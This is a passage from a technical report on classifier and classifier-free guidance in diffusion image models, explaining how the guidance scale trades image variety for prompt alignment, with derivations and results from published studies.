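3. When steps are small, $\log p(y|x)$ is nearly a straight line around $\mu$, with slope $g$.
4. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line only moves its mean, here by $\Sigma g$.

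The sampler therefore draws the next image from a bell curve with mean $\mu + s\,\Sigma g$ and covariance $\Sigma$, where $s$ is the classifier scale. Setting $s = 1$ follows the derivation exactly.

In practice, $s = 1$ was too weak for a model trained without categories. When Dhariwal and Nichol used it to generate Pembroke Welsh corgis, most of the images were not convincing. In these early experiments, the classifier gave finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the requested category, even though many visibly did not. Larger scales raised that probability to nearly 100%, and at $s = 10$ the corgis looked right.

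A scale $s$ above 1 is equivalent to replacing $p(y|x)$ with $p(y|x)^s$, which gives recognizable pictures more weight relative to ambiguous ones. If the classifier gives one picture a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, the first gets 1.5 times the weight of the second at $s = 1$ and about 58 times at $s = 10$.

Guidance also works on a model that already takes the category as input. In theory, $s$ corresponds to $w = 1 + s$ in this report's notation for such a model, and to $w = s$ for a model without categories. The results are for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels.

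| Model takes category | $s$ | Matching $w$ | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0 | 26.2 | 40 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 33.0 | 33 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| No | 10 | 10 | 12.0 | 95 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Yes | 0 | 1 | 10.9 | 101 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Yes | 1 | 2 | 4.6 | 187 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Yes | 10 | 11 | 9.1 | 284 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the class-conditional model, raising $w$ from 1 to 2 increases precision by 0.13 and lowers recall by 0.11. Raising it from 2 to 11 adds only 0.06 to precision and lowers recall by another 0.20, so each gain in precision comes with a much larger loss of recall. FID is best at an intermediate value of $w$.

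The two rows with $w = 1$ should describe the same distribution, but their FIDs are 33.0 and 10.9. With imperfect networks, the formula only roughly describes the generated images.

Precision and recall are estimates. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2023) point out in *TopP&R* that mislabeled images and other oddities in the real data can make the estimated region of real images too large. This is a reason to read little into differences of 0.01 or 0.02, but the changes here are far bigger.

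When Dhariwal and Nichol kept the seed fixed and raised $s$ from 0 to 5.5, some pictures changed drastically and others hardly at all. A picture that is already typical of its category probably changes little.

### Guidance compared with truncation and with better models

Dhariwal and Nichol also compared guidance with truncation in BigGAN-deep, at 128 pixels. Guidance had the better FID at any given Inception Score. It also gave better combinations of precision and recall up to a certain precision, but only truncation could go higher.

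At 256 pixels, the guided model's samples looked about as good as BigGAN-deep's and included kinds of images that were missing from the GAN's, such as close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos, and tench (a fish) with nobody holding them. Recall was 0.52 for the guided model and 0.28 for the GAN.

Changing the guidance scale trades precision against recall, but a better model can improve both. At 512 pixels, generating a small picture first and enlarging it with a second diffusion model cut the unguided FID from 23.2 to 10.0, and raised precision from 0.73 to 0.75 and recall from 0.60 to 0.64. Training the 128-pixel model for 4.36 million steps instead of 250,000, with $s$ fixed at 1, raised precision from 0.80 to 0.82 and recall from 0.50 to 0.54.

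### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier guidance needs a second network, and an ordinary classifier will not do because the network has to work on noisy images. The resulting FID and Inception Scores may also be misleading, because both metrics rely on a classifier, and following a classifier's gradient is a known way to fool one. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, investigated whether guidance would work without a classifier.

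Their method changes one line of the training code. For a randomly chosen share of the training images, often 10% or 20%, it replaces the category or caption with an empty one. A single network then learns to denoise both with the condition $c$ and with the empty condition $\varnothing$. Each sampling step runs as follows.

1. The network predicts the noise in the current image $z$ with the condition, $\epsilon(z,c)$.
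2. It predicts the noise again without the condition, $\epsilon(z,\varnothing)$.
3. The sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon(z,c) - \epsilon(z,\varnothing)\big]$$

4. It uses $\tilde\epsilon$ to estimate the clean image and moves to the next noise level as usual.

At $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and $w = 1$ is plain conditional sampling. Ho and Salimans assign 0 to plain conditional sampling, so their scales are 1 lower than the ones here. The same formula applies to estimates of the clean image. If a pixel's estimate is 0.40 without the prompt and 0.55 with it, guidance at $w = 3$ gives 0.40 + 3 × 0.15 = 0.85.

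The method is a form of classifier guidance with a classifier hidden in the model. By Bayes' rule, $p(c|x)$ is proportional to $p(x|c)/p(x)$, so a picture points strongly to a prompt if it is much more probable with the prompt than without it. The gradient of $\log p(c|x)$ is the difference between the two scores, which is what the sampler exaggerates. With exact scores, the distribution that CFG aims at, though it does not sample from it exactly, is the tilted distribution

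$$\tilde p(x|c) \propto p(x|c)\;p(c|x)^{\,w-1}$$

Suppose that, without guidance, a model produces two pictures equally often for "a corgi". One shows the whole dog and has $p(c|x) = 0.95$. In the other, a sofa hides half of the dog and $p(c|x)$ is 0.5. With guidance, the first picture is 1.9 times as probable as the second at $w = 2$, 13 times at $w = 5$ and 89 times at $w = 8$. Both are good pictures of corgis, but the model rarely produces the second kind when $w$ is high.

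Ho and Salimans illustrate the tilted distribution with three classes in a plane, each a round bell curve. As guidance grows stronger, each class moves away from the other two and loses its round shape, until most of its probability lies in a small region where the class is unmistakable. The parts nearest the other classes disappear first. For an image model, that would mean fewer pictures of malamutes that could be mistaken for huskies.

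The difference between the two network outputs in CFG is generally not the gradient of any actual classifier. A classifier derived from an imperfect generative model can also be poor, so experiments are needed to determine whether CFG works.

### The original ImageNet sweeps

Ho and Salimans tested scales from 1 to 5 on two models, with 50,000 pictures per scale. These figures are for the 64-pixel model trained with 10% empty conditions and the 128-pixel model with 256 sampling steps.

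| $w$ | 64 pixels: FID | Inception Score | 128 pixels: FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 54 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 93 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 5.74 | 119 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2 | 12.60 | 170 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 21.03 | 226 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 26.22 | 260 | 21.53 | 421 |

As with truncation in BigGAN, the Inception Score keeps rising as $w$ increases, while FID improves and then gets worse. (The paper's text describes FID as falling steadily with $w$, but its tables show it rising after an initial fall.) Sampling used no classifier, so the gains cannot come from fooling a classifier with its own gradients.

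The best FID came at very weak guidance, $w = 1.1$ and $w = 1.3$. The 64-pixel model was already close to the real distribution without guidance ($w = 1$), so guidance could improve it only slightly. By $w = 2$, its samples were much further from the real images than they were without guidance.

Strong guidance also made generated images much more recognizable than real photographs. At 128 pixels, Brock and colleagues measured Inception Scores of 166 for ImageNet's validation images and 233 for its training images, which score higher because the classifier was trained on them. At $w = 2$, the guided model exceeded both scores, and its images were more typical of their categories than the photographs it was trained on.

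Ho and Salimans illustrate the loss of variety within a category by comparing grids of malamutes made from the same seeds at different scales. As the scale increases, the dogs look cleaner and more alike. They also note saturated colors at $w = 4$, and warn that the lost variety could do harm in applications where some parts of the data are already underrepresented.

Using 10% or 20% empty conditions made little difference, but 50% gave worse trade-offs between FID and Inception Score. The main practical drawback is slower sampling, because each step runs the network twice. With half as many steps for a fair comparison, the 128-pixel model's best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than the 2.97 Dhariwal and Nichol reached with a classifier.

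### Text-to-image models and higher scales

GLIDE applied guidance to text prompts. After the main training, Nichol and colleagues continued training the model with 20% of the captions left empty. They then compared CFG with CLIP guidance, which follows the gradient of the CLIP similarity between picture and caption instead of a classifier's gradient. The prompts came from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs.

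Raising either scale improved precision and the Inception Score but lowered recall and eventually worsened FID. CFG gave better or nearly equal trade-offs on these measures. CLIP guidance achieved much higher CLIP scores, but human raters preferred CFG. They compared two images at a time and chose the more realistic one or the better match to the caption. Nichol and colleagues converted these choices into Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

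| Sampling | Realism | Match to caption |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −89 | −106 |
| CLIP guidance, scale 2 | −73 | 29 |
| CFG, $w = 3$ | 83 | 111 |

These ratings imply that a picture made with CFG would beat an unguided one about 73% of the time on realism and 78% of the time on matching the caption. Nichol and colleagues suspect that CLIP guidance mostly exploited weaknesses in CLIP, which was used both to guide the pictures and to score them.

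The ratings also explain why guidance caught on so quickly. Changing one number at sampling time raised realism scores more than making the model almost 12 times larger. In a separate comparison, a version of GLIDE with 300 million parameters (adjustable weights) scored 28 for realism at $w = 4$, while the full model, with 3.5 billion, scored −24 without guidance.

GLIDE had its best FID at $w = 1.5$, but raters preferred $w = 3$, which Nichol and colleagues used for their human evaluations. A rater who sees one picture per model cannot notice that another seed would give almost the same picture, so the loss of variety did not count against the higher scale. The loss did show in a version of GLIDE trained on filtered data, which tended to produce Western stereotypes for prompts such as "a religious place", and Nichol and colleagues observed that CFG amplified the model's biases.

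Higher scales had a second problem, which was that they made pictures garish or incoherent. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) traced this to pixel values going out of range. Their model, the first version of Google's Imagen, represents pixels as values between −1 and 1, but guidance can push its estimates beyond those limits. The pixel with estimates of 0.40 and 0.55, for example, reaches 1.6 at $w = 8$. The network was not trained on such values, and each step builds on the previous one, so the errors accumulate.

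Cutting every estimate off at −1 and 1 prevents blank images, but many pixels then get stuck at the limits, and colors still saturate. Saharia and colleagues therefore introduced dynamic thresholding. At each step, the sampler sets $a$ to a fixed percentile of the absolute pixel values. If $a$ is greater than 1, it cuts the estimates off at $-a$ and $a$ and divides everything by $a$. With $a = 2$, the pixel at 1.6 becomes 0.8 and stays distinct from brighter ones. This method made pictures generated at high guidance scales more realistic and improved how well they matched their prompts.

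Strong guidance has two separate drawbacks, garish colors and reduced variety. The garish colors came from a numerical side effect, much of which was removed by a change to the sampler called dynamic thresholding. But dynamic thresholding only rescales pixel values, so it probably doesn't bring back lost poses or compositions. Because it makes images at high guidance scales look good, it may even have encouraged people to give up more variety.

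The choice of guidance scale for Imagen also depended on the measure. To get Imagen's best FID on COCO, 7.27, Saharia and colleagues used $w = 1.35$ in the model that generates the initial 64-pixel picture and $w = 8$ in the model that enlarges it, where the composition is already fixed.

To compare versions of Imagen, Saharia and colleagues varied the guidance scale $w$ and plotted FID against CLIP score, producing one curve per version. A curve that is better on both measures indicates a better model rather than a different choice of scale. Enlarging the text encoder improved the whole curve more than enlarging the image network did.

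These curves show the trade-off between FID and prompt alignment. They reveal little about how varied the images for a single prompt are, because the FID came from 30,000 different captions. The human evaluation didn't measure this variety either. For each of 200 difficult prompts, raters compared sets of eight images from Imagen with sets of eight from other models, but the questions covered only fidelity and alignment.

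## What guidance does to the distribution of images

Variety falls as the guidance scale rises in all these experiments, but we cannot tell from them how much of the loss a better sampler could avoid. A case simple enough to solve exactly is more informative.

Suppose a single number $x$ describes each picture. Pictures that go with the prompt follow N(1, 1), a bell curve with mean 1 and variance 1, and all pictures together follow N(0, 2). At $w = 4$, the tilted distribution, which CFG aims at, is

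$$\tilde p(x|c) \propto \frac{p(x|c)^4}{p(x)^3} \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{4(x-1)^2}{2}+\frac{3x^2}{4}\Big) \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{(x-1.6)^2}{2\times 0.4}\Big)$$

This is N(1.6, 0.4). The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.63, and the center moves from 1 to 1.6, away from 0, where pictures in general are most common. The center moves this way because $p(c|x)$ is highest at $x = 2$. Pictures near 2 are somewhat less common than pictures near 1 for this prompt, but much less common overall, so they are stronger evidence for the prompt. As $w$ grows, the tilted distribution concentrates around $x = 2$.

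### The least that extra alignment can cost

Metzer and colleagues ask how much alignment any method could gain for a given departure from plain conditional sampling. They measure alignment with the classifier hidden in the model:

$$T(x) = \log\frac{p(x|c)}{p(x)}$$

Up to a constant, $T$ equals $\log p(c|x)$. For any distribution $q$ of generated pictures, the alignment gain $A$ and the perception cost $C$ are

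$$A[q] = \mathbb{E}_q T - \mathbb{E}_{p(x|c)} T \qquad C[q] = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(x|c)\big)$$

For N(1.6, 0.4), the average log-probability that the hidden classifier gives to the prompt rises by 0.36 nats, but the distribution is 0.34 nats away from what the model generates at $w = 1$.

The proof that no distribution does better takes two steps. First, take the logarithm of the tilted distribution, which is $\log p(x|c) + (w-1)T(x) - F$, where $F$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then insert it into the KL divergence between $q$ and the tilted distribution and rearrange:

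$$C[q] = (w-1)\,\mathbb{E}_q T - F + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\tilde p)$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only if $q$ is the tilted distribution $\tilde p$. Any other distribution with the same cost as $\tilde p$ therefore has a smaller gain, by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(q\|\tilde p)/(w-1)$.

In the example, a sampler could diverge from the original distribution by the same 0.34 nats in other ways. Shifting the whole bell curve to 1.82 without narrowing it would raise alignment by only 0.24. Narrowing the curve to a variance of 0.24 without moving it would raise alignment by 0.19. The tilted distribution shifts and narrows the curve, which raises alignment by 0.36. So even the best possible way of raising alignment for this amount of divergence narrows the distribution here.

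The next table shows how the tilted distribution changes as $w$ rises. The last column gives coverage relative to $w = 1$, a measure explained below.

| $w$ | Center | Standard deviation | Alignment gain | Perception cost | Coverage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 73% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 50% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 33% |
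| 16 | 1.88 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 1.02 | 23% |

Raising $w$ from 1 to 2 increases alignment by 0.22 nats and distance by 0.09. Raising it from 8 to 16 increases alignment by only about 0.04 and distance by 0.35. Metzer and colleagues prove that, in general, the frontier of best possible combinations is convex and has slope $w - 1$. A small gain in alignment therefore adds an equal amount of distance at $w = 2$ and 15 times as much at $w = 16$. In the example, the gain in alignment can never exceed 0.5, while the distance grows without limit.

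### What the bound leaves open

The perception cost measures how far the pictures are from the model's own conditional distribution, flaws included. Despite its name, it does not measure how good they look to people. If every picture below 0 in the example were blurry, guidance would please viewers by removing most of them, but the perception cost would still be 0.34.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, distinguish perceived quality from closeness to the true distribution, and note that generated images can even look better than real ones. They describe two ways guidance could improve images. Even with a perfect model, guidance may produce a more attractive distribution, for example by favoring isolated subjects over clutter. Or it may keep the sampler in regions that the model learned well, which reduces its errors. They demonstrate the second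 effect on a one-dimensional distribution with one dominant cluster, using a small network that learned the score accurately near that cluster and poorly elsewhere. With guidance at $w = 3$, samples from the network and samples from the exact score both gathered around the cluster and differed less from each other than they did without guidance.

### Coverage

To bring in variety, Metzer and colleagues compare the generated pictures with everything the model would produce without a prompt. The coverage loss $V$ and the coverage index $N$ are

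$$V = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(x)\big) \qquad N = e^{-V}$$

If $q$ kept some of the model's pictures in their original proportions and dropped the rest, $N$ would be the share it kept. In the example, the prompt alone reduces coverage to $N = 71\%$, since N(1, 1) has $V = 0.35$. Guidance at $w = 4$ then adds a loss equal to the alignment gain plus the perception cost, 0.36 + 0.34 = 0.70 nats. This halves coverage to 35%, since $e^{-0.70}$ is about 0.50.

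About 0.46 of those 0.70 nats come from the narrower spread, and the other 0.24 come from the shift toward 1.6, where pictures are rarer overall. A shift alone does not make pictures more alike, so coverage loss is related to diversity loss but not identical to it.

### Why the CFG sampler misses the tilted distribution

To sample from N(1.6, 0.4), a diffusion sampler needs the score of this distribution with noise added, which at noise level $\sigma$ is N(1.6, 0.4 + $\sigma^2$). CFG instead adds the noise first, giving N(1, 1 + $\sigma^2$) and N(0, 2 + $\sigma^2$), and then tilts the first against the second. At $\sigma = 1$ the sampler should follow the score of N(1.6, 1.4), but CFG follows that of N(2, 1). At $\sigma = 10$ CFG's distribution is centered at 3.9 instead of 1.6. The two agree only when no noise is left, and by then it is too late to undo the shift from earlier steps.

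Bradley and Nakkiran solved the sampling equations for two bell curves with the same variances as these. The tilted distribution has variance $2/(w+1)$. CFG with fresh noise at each step gives $(2-2^{2-2w})/(2w-1)$, and CFG without fresh noise gives $2^{1-w}$. Both of their curves are centered on 0, but the variances do not depend on the centers. Solving the same equations with the running example's centers gives these results at $w = 4$.

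| Distribution | Center | Standard deviation | Alignment gain | Perception cost | Coverage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 1.60 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 50% |
| CFG, fresh noise at each step | 1.88 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 34% |
| CFG, no fresh noise | 2.22 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 17% |

Both versions go further than the tilted distribution and lose more variety. The version without fresh noise goes past 2, the point most typical of the prompt. It needs 1.34 nats for its gain, while a tilted distribution with a higher $w$ would need only 0.89 for the same gain. The guided output thus depends on the choice of sampler, which makes no difference at $w = 1$. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two versions still tend to look similar on real image models, but they do not explain why.

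They also found that, when steps are small, each step of CFG with fresh noise is equivalent to a plain conditional denoising step followed by a small noisy move toward a tilted version of the current noisy distribution. The tilt has strength $2w - 1$, or 7 at $w = 4$. One such move per noise level is not enough to reach the tilted distribution, so the final pictures do not follow it. On Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model from Stability AI, repeating the noisy move several times per level tended to improve the pictures, while raising the guidance strength tended to improve how well they matched the prompt. With enough repetitions, the pictures were sometimes good without any guidance.

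In some cases CFG narrows the output even though the tilted distribution does not change. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, consider two classes that do not overlap. Every picture in the first class then has $p(c|x) = 1$, so raising this probability to a higher power has no effect, and the tilted distribution is the same at every $w$. But adding noise makes the classes overlap, and while they overlap, CFG pushes samples away from the other class. For two classes that lie on separate intervals, they prove that strong guidance puts almost all samples close to the outer edge of their interval. They call these outputs archetypes. The hidden classifier does not favor them, since $p(c|x)$ is the same for every picture in the class.

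The same analysis offers an explanation for the distorted pictures at very high scales. Under strong guidance, a sample first swings out past the edge of its class and then comes back. Outside, it passes through regions that training examples almost never reach, so the learned score can be wrong there. Chidambaram and colleagues construct cases in which an arbitrarily small average error in the score stops the sample from returning when $w$ is large enough. They suggest choosing the largest scale at which samples do not swing out and back.

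### Measurements on real models

Metzer and colleagues calculated gain, cost and coverage for several image models using only the two predictions that CFG already makes. The divergences follow from how much the prediction with the prompt differs from the one without it. For CFG with fresh noise at each step, the cost is

$$C_Q = \frac{(w-1)^2}{2}\,I_w$$

where $I_w$ adds up the squared difference between the two estimates of the clean image along the sampler's path. This formula covers every intermediate image, so it can exceed the cost of the finished pictures, and Metzer and colleagues estimate by how much.

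The measurements also stop at a noise level of about 3, roughly three times the spread of the latent values, because errors in the learned denoisers dominate the calculation below that level. At this noise level, an image's subject is only partly visible. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, the hidden classifier of DiT-XL/2, a class-conditional diffusion model, correctly identified the class of 58% of the noisy images, compared with 10% by chance. The measurements therefore reflect subject and composition more than texture.

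On DiT-XL/2, CFG fell well short of the frontier. At $w = 3$, its zebra pictures had a divergence of at least 10.1 nats, whereas a tilted distribution with the same gain would have a divergence of 3.9. At $w = 5$ the figures were 43 and 11. Up to $w = 3$, the finished pictures diverged more than their gain required in all ten classes that Metzer and colleagues examined. At $w = 5$ the estimates for volcano, coral reef and football helmet were too imprecise to show whether this was still true. CFG also fell below the estimated frontier for all ten prompts tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for both prompts tested on FLUX.2 Klein 4B. For one of these, the corgi prompt, at least 40% to 65% of the gap came from the finished pictures at most of the scales tested. All these estimates treat the learned denoisers as exact, although they are only approximate.

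Part of the loss of variety comes from the sampler and could in principle be avoided. Adaptive projected guidance, a variant of classifier-free guidance (CFG) designed to reduce oversaturation, recovers some of it. For the same loss of variety, it gained about 20% to 30% more alignment than CFG on three FLUX.2 test cases. On DiT-XL/2 the average improvement was only about 5%, and it did 15% worse than CFG on one of six classes.

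Each model's curve of gain against cost is measured relative to its own unguided pictures, so a higher curve does not mean a better model. For "a photo of a zebra", FLUX.2 Klein 4B had a higher curve than the larger 9B version. The 4B model put its zebras in natural surroundings, while the 9B model put them on plain white backgrounds, so Metzer and colleagues suspect that the hidden classifier rewards the whole scene that usually goes with a prompt.

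DINOv2, a network that had no part in generating the pictures, provided a check on the cost. The distance between guided and unguided pictures in DINOv2's embeddings grew with every increase in $w$ for all 100 ImageNet classes tested, and for 28 of 30 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The cost thus reflects a change that can be measured with a separate network, but this check doesn't show whether the change improves the pictures.

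### Does coverage track visible variety?

Before guidance, more specific prompts reduce coverage roughly as expected. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the loss due to the prompt alone was 0.7 nats for "a photo", 4.0 for a photo of an animal, 6.0 for a dog and 11.3 for a golden retriever. Metzer and colleagues compared such values with the share of COCO photographs that match each prompt. Halving the share should add log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss. The fitted line gave about 0.63, though individual prompts could be several nats off.

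The table gives rank correlations between coverage and the Vendi score across 100 ImageNet classes. The Vendi score for each class is calculated from DINOv2 embeddings of its images.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Coverage before guidance and variety of real photographs | 0.60 |
| Coverage before guidance and variety of unguided samples | 0.63 |
| Coverage and variety lost by the tilted distribution, $w = 1.5$ | 0.79 |
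| The same, $w = 2$ | 0.75 |
| Coverage and variety lost by the CFG sampler, $w = 1.5$ | 0.53 |
| The same, $w = 2$ | 0.46 |

The last two rows matter most in practice, and they show the weakest agreement. For the sampler people actually use, coverage loss is only a moderate guide to which classes lose the most variety. Agreement looks much better within a single class, where coverage and the Vendi score rank the scales from $w = 1$ to 5 in the same order for 28 of 30 classes, but this is an easier test because both measures usually fall as $w$ rises. The Vendi score also levels off while coverage keeps falling, which Metzer and colleagues attribute to differences in pose and background that guidance does not remove.

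For text prompts, the evidence is mostly visual. On FLUX.2, prompts that lost more coverage were roughly those whose pictures had visibly converged more. Pictures of corgis in space have several typical poses and settings, and guidance removed some of them entirely, an effect that the single bell curve cannot represent.

### Three stages of sampling with several modes

Jin, Shi and Gu (2025), in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, study a prompt whose images form several modes. They model all images together as a single round bell curve centered on 0 and the images for the prompt as a mixture of narrower bell curves, and they use a sampler that adds no fresh noise. They find that guidance acts differently at three stages.

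**Direction shift.** At high noise the modes blur together, so the score mainly reflects the average picture for the prompt, and guidance pulls samples toward $w$ times this average. In the running example, CFG pulls samples toward a point near 4 at high noise, although the prompt's average is 1. If a prompt instead has one mode at −1 with 30% of the pictures and another at 1 with 70%, the average is 0.4, so at $w = 4$ the early pull is toward 1.6, beyond the larger mode. Samples also end up further from 0 than they should be, which Jin and colleagues link to oversaturated colors.

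In the mode separation stage, as the noise falls, the space divides into regions that each lead to one mode. For two modes at equal distance from 0, Jin and colleagues prove that some region leads to the smaller mode however large the guidance scale $w$ is. But the first stage has already moved most samples elsewhere, so few reach that region and the smaller mode nearly disappears from the output.

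Near the end of sampling, each sample is close to one mode, and guidance pulls it toward the center of that mode more strongly than sampling without guidance would. Two samples in the same mode therefore finish closer together, and the images lose small variations, such as differences in texture.

How much of this loss the sampler causes depends on the other pictures in the data. In Jin and colleagues' setting, the tilted distribution also suppresses the smaller mode. With well-separated modes of equal width, the split of 30 to 70 becomes $0.3^4$ to $0.7^4$, or about 3% to 97%. The smaller mode is weaker evidence of the prompt here because other prompts account for more of the pictures around it. If no other prompt produced pictures in either mode, both would be equally strong evidence, and the tilted distribution would keep the split at 30 to 70. The sampler also sometimes removes less than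 the tilted distribution does, as in Metzer and colleagues' one-dimensional mixture, where CFG keeps some samples in a mode that the tilted distribution drops.

Jin and colleagues tested the first and third stages on a text-to-image model. They generated pictures from a prompt about a clean bathroom with the guidance scale high throughout, high only early on, or high only later. Most pictures had large windows and cool colors when the scale was high throughout or only early on. Layouts and colors varied more when it was high only later.

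To test the late stage, they used a prompt for a futuristic city at sunset. They ran the sampler part of the way from one seed, made several copies of the unfinished picture, added a small amount of different noise to each, and continued. With low guidance throughout, the finished pictures had a mean squared difference of 0.0103. Raising the guidance scale for the last part reduced this to 0.0025, and the flying cars became nearly identical across the pictures. Each test used a single prompt, but the results fit the theory that composition depends on early guidance and small details on late guidance.

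This suggests a guidance schedule that starts low, peaks in the middle and ends low. Jin and colleagues compared such a schedule with constant guidance, using ten network evaluations per image. They report FID and ImageReward, a preference scorer like HPSv2.

| Guidance | ImageReward, $w = 3$ | ImageReward, $w = 9$ | FID, $w = 3$ | FID, $w = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.89 | 0.22 | 28.3 | 39.0 |
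| Low, high, low | 0.86 | 0.93 | 27.9 | 30.3 |

Most of the benefit appears at the high scale, where constant guidance does serious damage. When each method uses its best scale, the schedule still leads, but only by 0.95 to 0.89 on ImageReward and 27.7 to 28.3 on FID. Neither metric measures per-prompt diversity, so the main evidence that the schedule preserves variety is the example pictures.

### What changes in high dimensions

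The examples so far use one dimension, and images have thousands. Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2026), in *Overshoot and Shrinkage in Classifier-Free Guidance*, prove that both the shift and the narrowing can vanish as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. Their main result concerns two classes with these properties:

- each class is a single round bell curve, and the two are equally common and equally wide;
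- the distance between their centers grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, so the classes separate more and more clearly;
- the sampler has the exact score, and $w$ stays fixed as $d$ grows.

Under these conditions, sampling has two phases. In the first, the noisy image could still end in either class, and guidance pushes it faster toward the requested one. In the second, the class is settled. The predictions with and without the condition are then almost identical, so guidance, which amplifies the difference between them, has almost no effect. Samples that guidance pushed too far return to the normal path before the second phase, when everything apart from the class takes shape. The output therefore follows the unguided conditional distribution, whatever the value of $w$.

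This does not contradict the result of Chidambaram and colleagues, who also study separate classes but in one dimension, where the difference between the two predictions fades too slowly for samples to recover. For large but finite $d$, an overshoot remains. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, finds that its relative size is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a hundred times as many dimensions would make it about ten times smaller. The variance along the line between the two classes also stays below its correct value, while the variance in all other directions is unaffected.

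In simulations with $d = 200$, the spread along this line stayed at 1.00 even at $w = 21$. With $d = 5$ it fell to 0.85 at $w = 2.5$ and 0.83 at $w = 21$, and the samples overshot the mean.

Image models work with far more than 200 numbers per picture, yet the corgi pictures still converge, so a large number of dimensions is not enough to prevent the loss of variety. If we add 9,999 dimensions to the running example that vary in the same way with and without the prompt, guidance leaves them all alone, and CFG without fresh noise still produces a standard deviation of 0.35 in the original dimension. The theorem applies only if classes become easier to tell apart as dimensions are added. Two unrelated ImageNet categories may come close to this, but a text prompt has many near neighbors. Pictures for "a corgi in space" overlap with those for "a dog in a spacesuit", and some features of a picture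 remain ambiguous until late in sampling.

The theorem also assumes that the requested class is a single bell curve. If a prompt covers several poses and sampling settles on one while guidance is active, early guidance can still favor one pose over another, as in Jin and colleagues' first stage.

Measurements on trained models partly support the two-phase account. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues tracked the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores in four models, including DiT-XL/2 and two text-to-image models. In each, the difference rose and then fell during sampling, as it did in their simulated mixtures. Metzer and colleagues, who weight the difference by noise level, found that it stayed large down to the lowest noise levels. They could not tell how much of it reflected real differences in fine detail rather than error in the learned denoisers. The sampler amplifies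 the difference in either case, so guidance in a trained model may continue to affect the image after its subject is settled.

Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues also tried a remedy, a variant of CFG that changes the guidance strength during sampling according to the size of the difference between the two scores. It improved FID from 2.24 to 2.09 and recall from 0.575 to 0.596 on DiT-XL/2, and FID from 2.23 to 1.86 and recall from 0.582 to 0.600 on EDM2-S, another ImageNet model. Both measures improved, so standard CFG was losing some variety unnecessarily. The researchers acknowledge, however, that a theory that assumes exact scores cannot explain why guidance improves pictures.

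## Guidance by a weaker model: better images without less variety

Trained networks never learn the exact score, and guidance may improve images partly by correcting their errors. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) tested whether a sampler could keep this correction without CFG's loss of variety. Their method, autoguidance, replaces CFG's unconditional prediction with one from a smaller, less trained version of the same model, given the same category or prompt. The sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions using CFG's formula, so $w = 1$ again means no guidance.

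### Why moving away from a worse model can help

The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Diffusion training tends to be mass-covering, so a network with limited capacity spreads its probability too widely.
2. Some samples then land where there is almost no real data. These outliers are the malformed pictures. The learned score is also unreliable there.
3. A smaller, less trained network makes similar errors in the same places, but larger ones.
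4. The two estimates therefore differ most where the main model fits badly, and the difference points back toward the data.
5. Exaggerating the difference pulls outliers in. Where the two models agree, guidance changes almost nothing.

Suppose again that a single number describes each picture. Its standard deviation is 1 for real pictures, 1.1 for the main model's and 1.21 for the weaker model's, all with the same center. Values more than 3 from the center make up 0.3% of real pictures, 0.6% of the main model's and 1.3% of the weaker model's. With autoguidance at weight $w$, solving the sampling equations without fresh noise gives a standard deviation of $1.1^{\,2-w}$. At $w = 2$ this is 1, so the output matches the real distribution. At $w = 4$ it is 0.83, so too much autoguidance also removes real variety.

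CFG contains some of the same correction, because its unconditional network is also a weaker model. It has to cover every category at once and usually gets only a small share of the training. EDM2-S has an FID of 2.56 when given the category and 11.67 without it. But the unconditional network also models a different distribution, that of all images. The difference between the two predictions therefore also pushes images toward whatever sets the prompt apart, which makes them less varied. *AudioMoG*, a 2025 paper on sound generation, points out that a better unconditional model gives CFG a weaker correction.

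Karras and colleagues illustrated the argument with two classes in a plane, each shaped like a thin, branching twig. A small network without guidance placed many samples in the empty space between the branches. CFG at $w = 4$ removed these outliers but also emptied whole branches and the area near the other class. Lengthening the score vectors, which resembles lowering the temperature, left the outer branches empty. Autoguidance moved the samples onto the branches without systematically dropping any part of the twig.

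### Results on ImageNet

The last column of the table is calculated like FID, but from DINOv2 embeddings. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Guidance | FID | DINOv2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 512 pixels | None | 2.56 | 68.6 |
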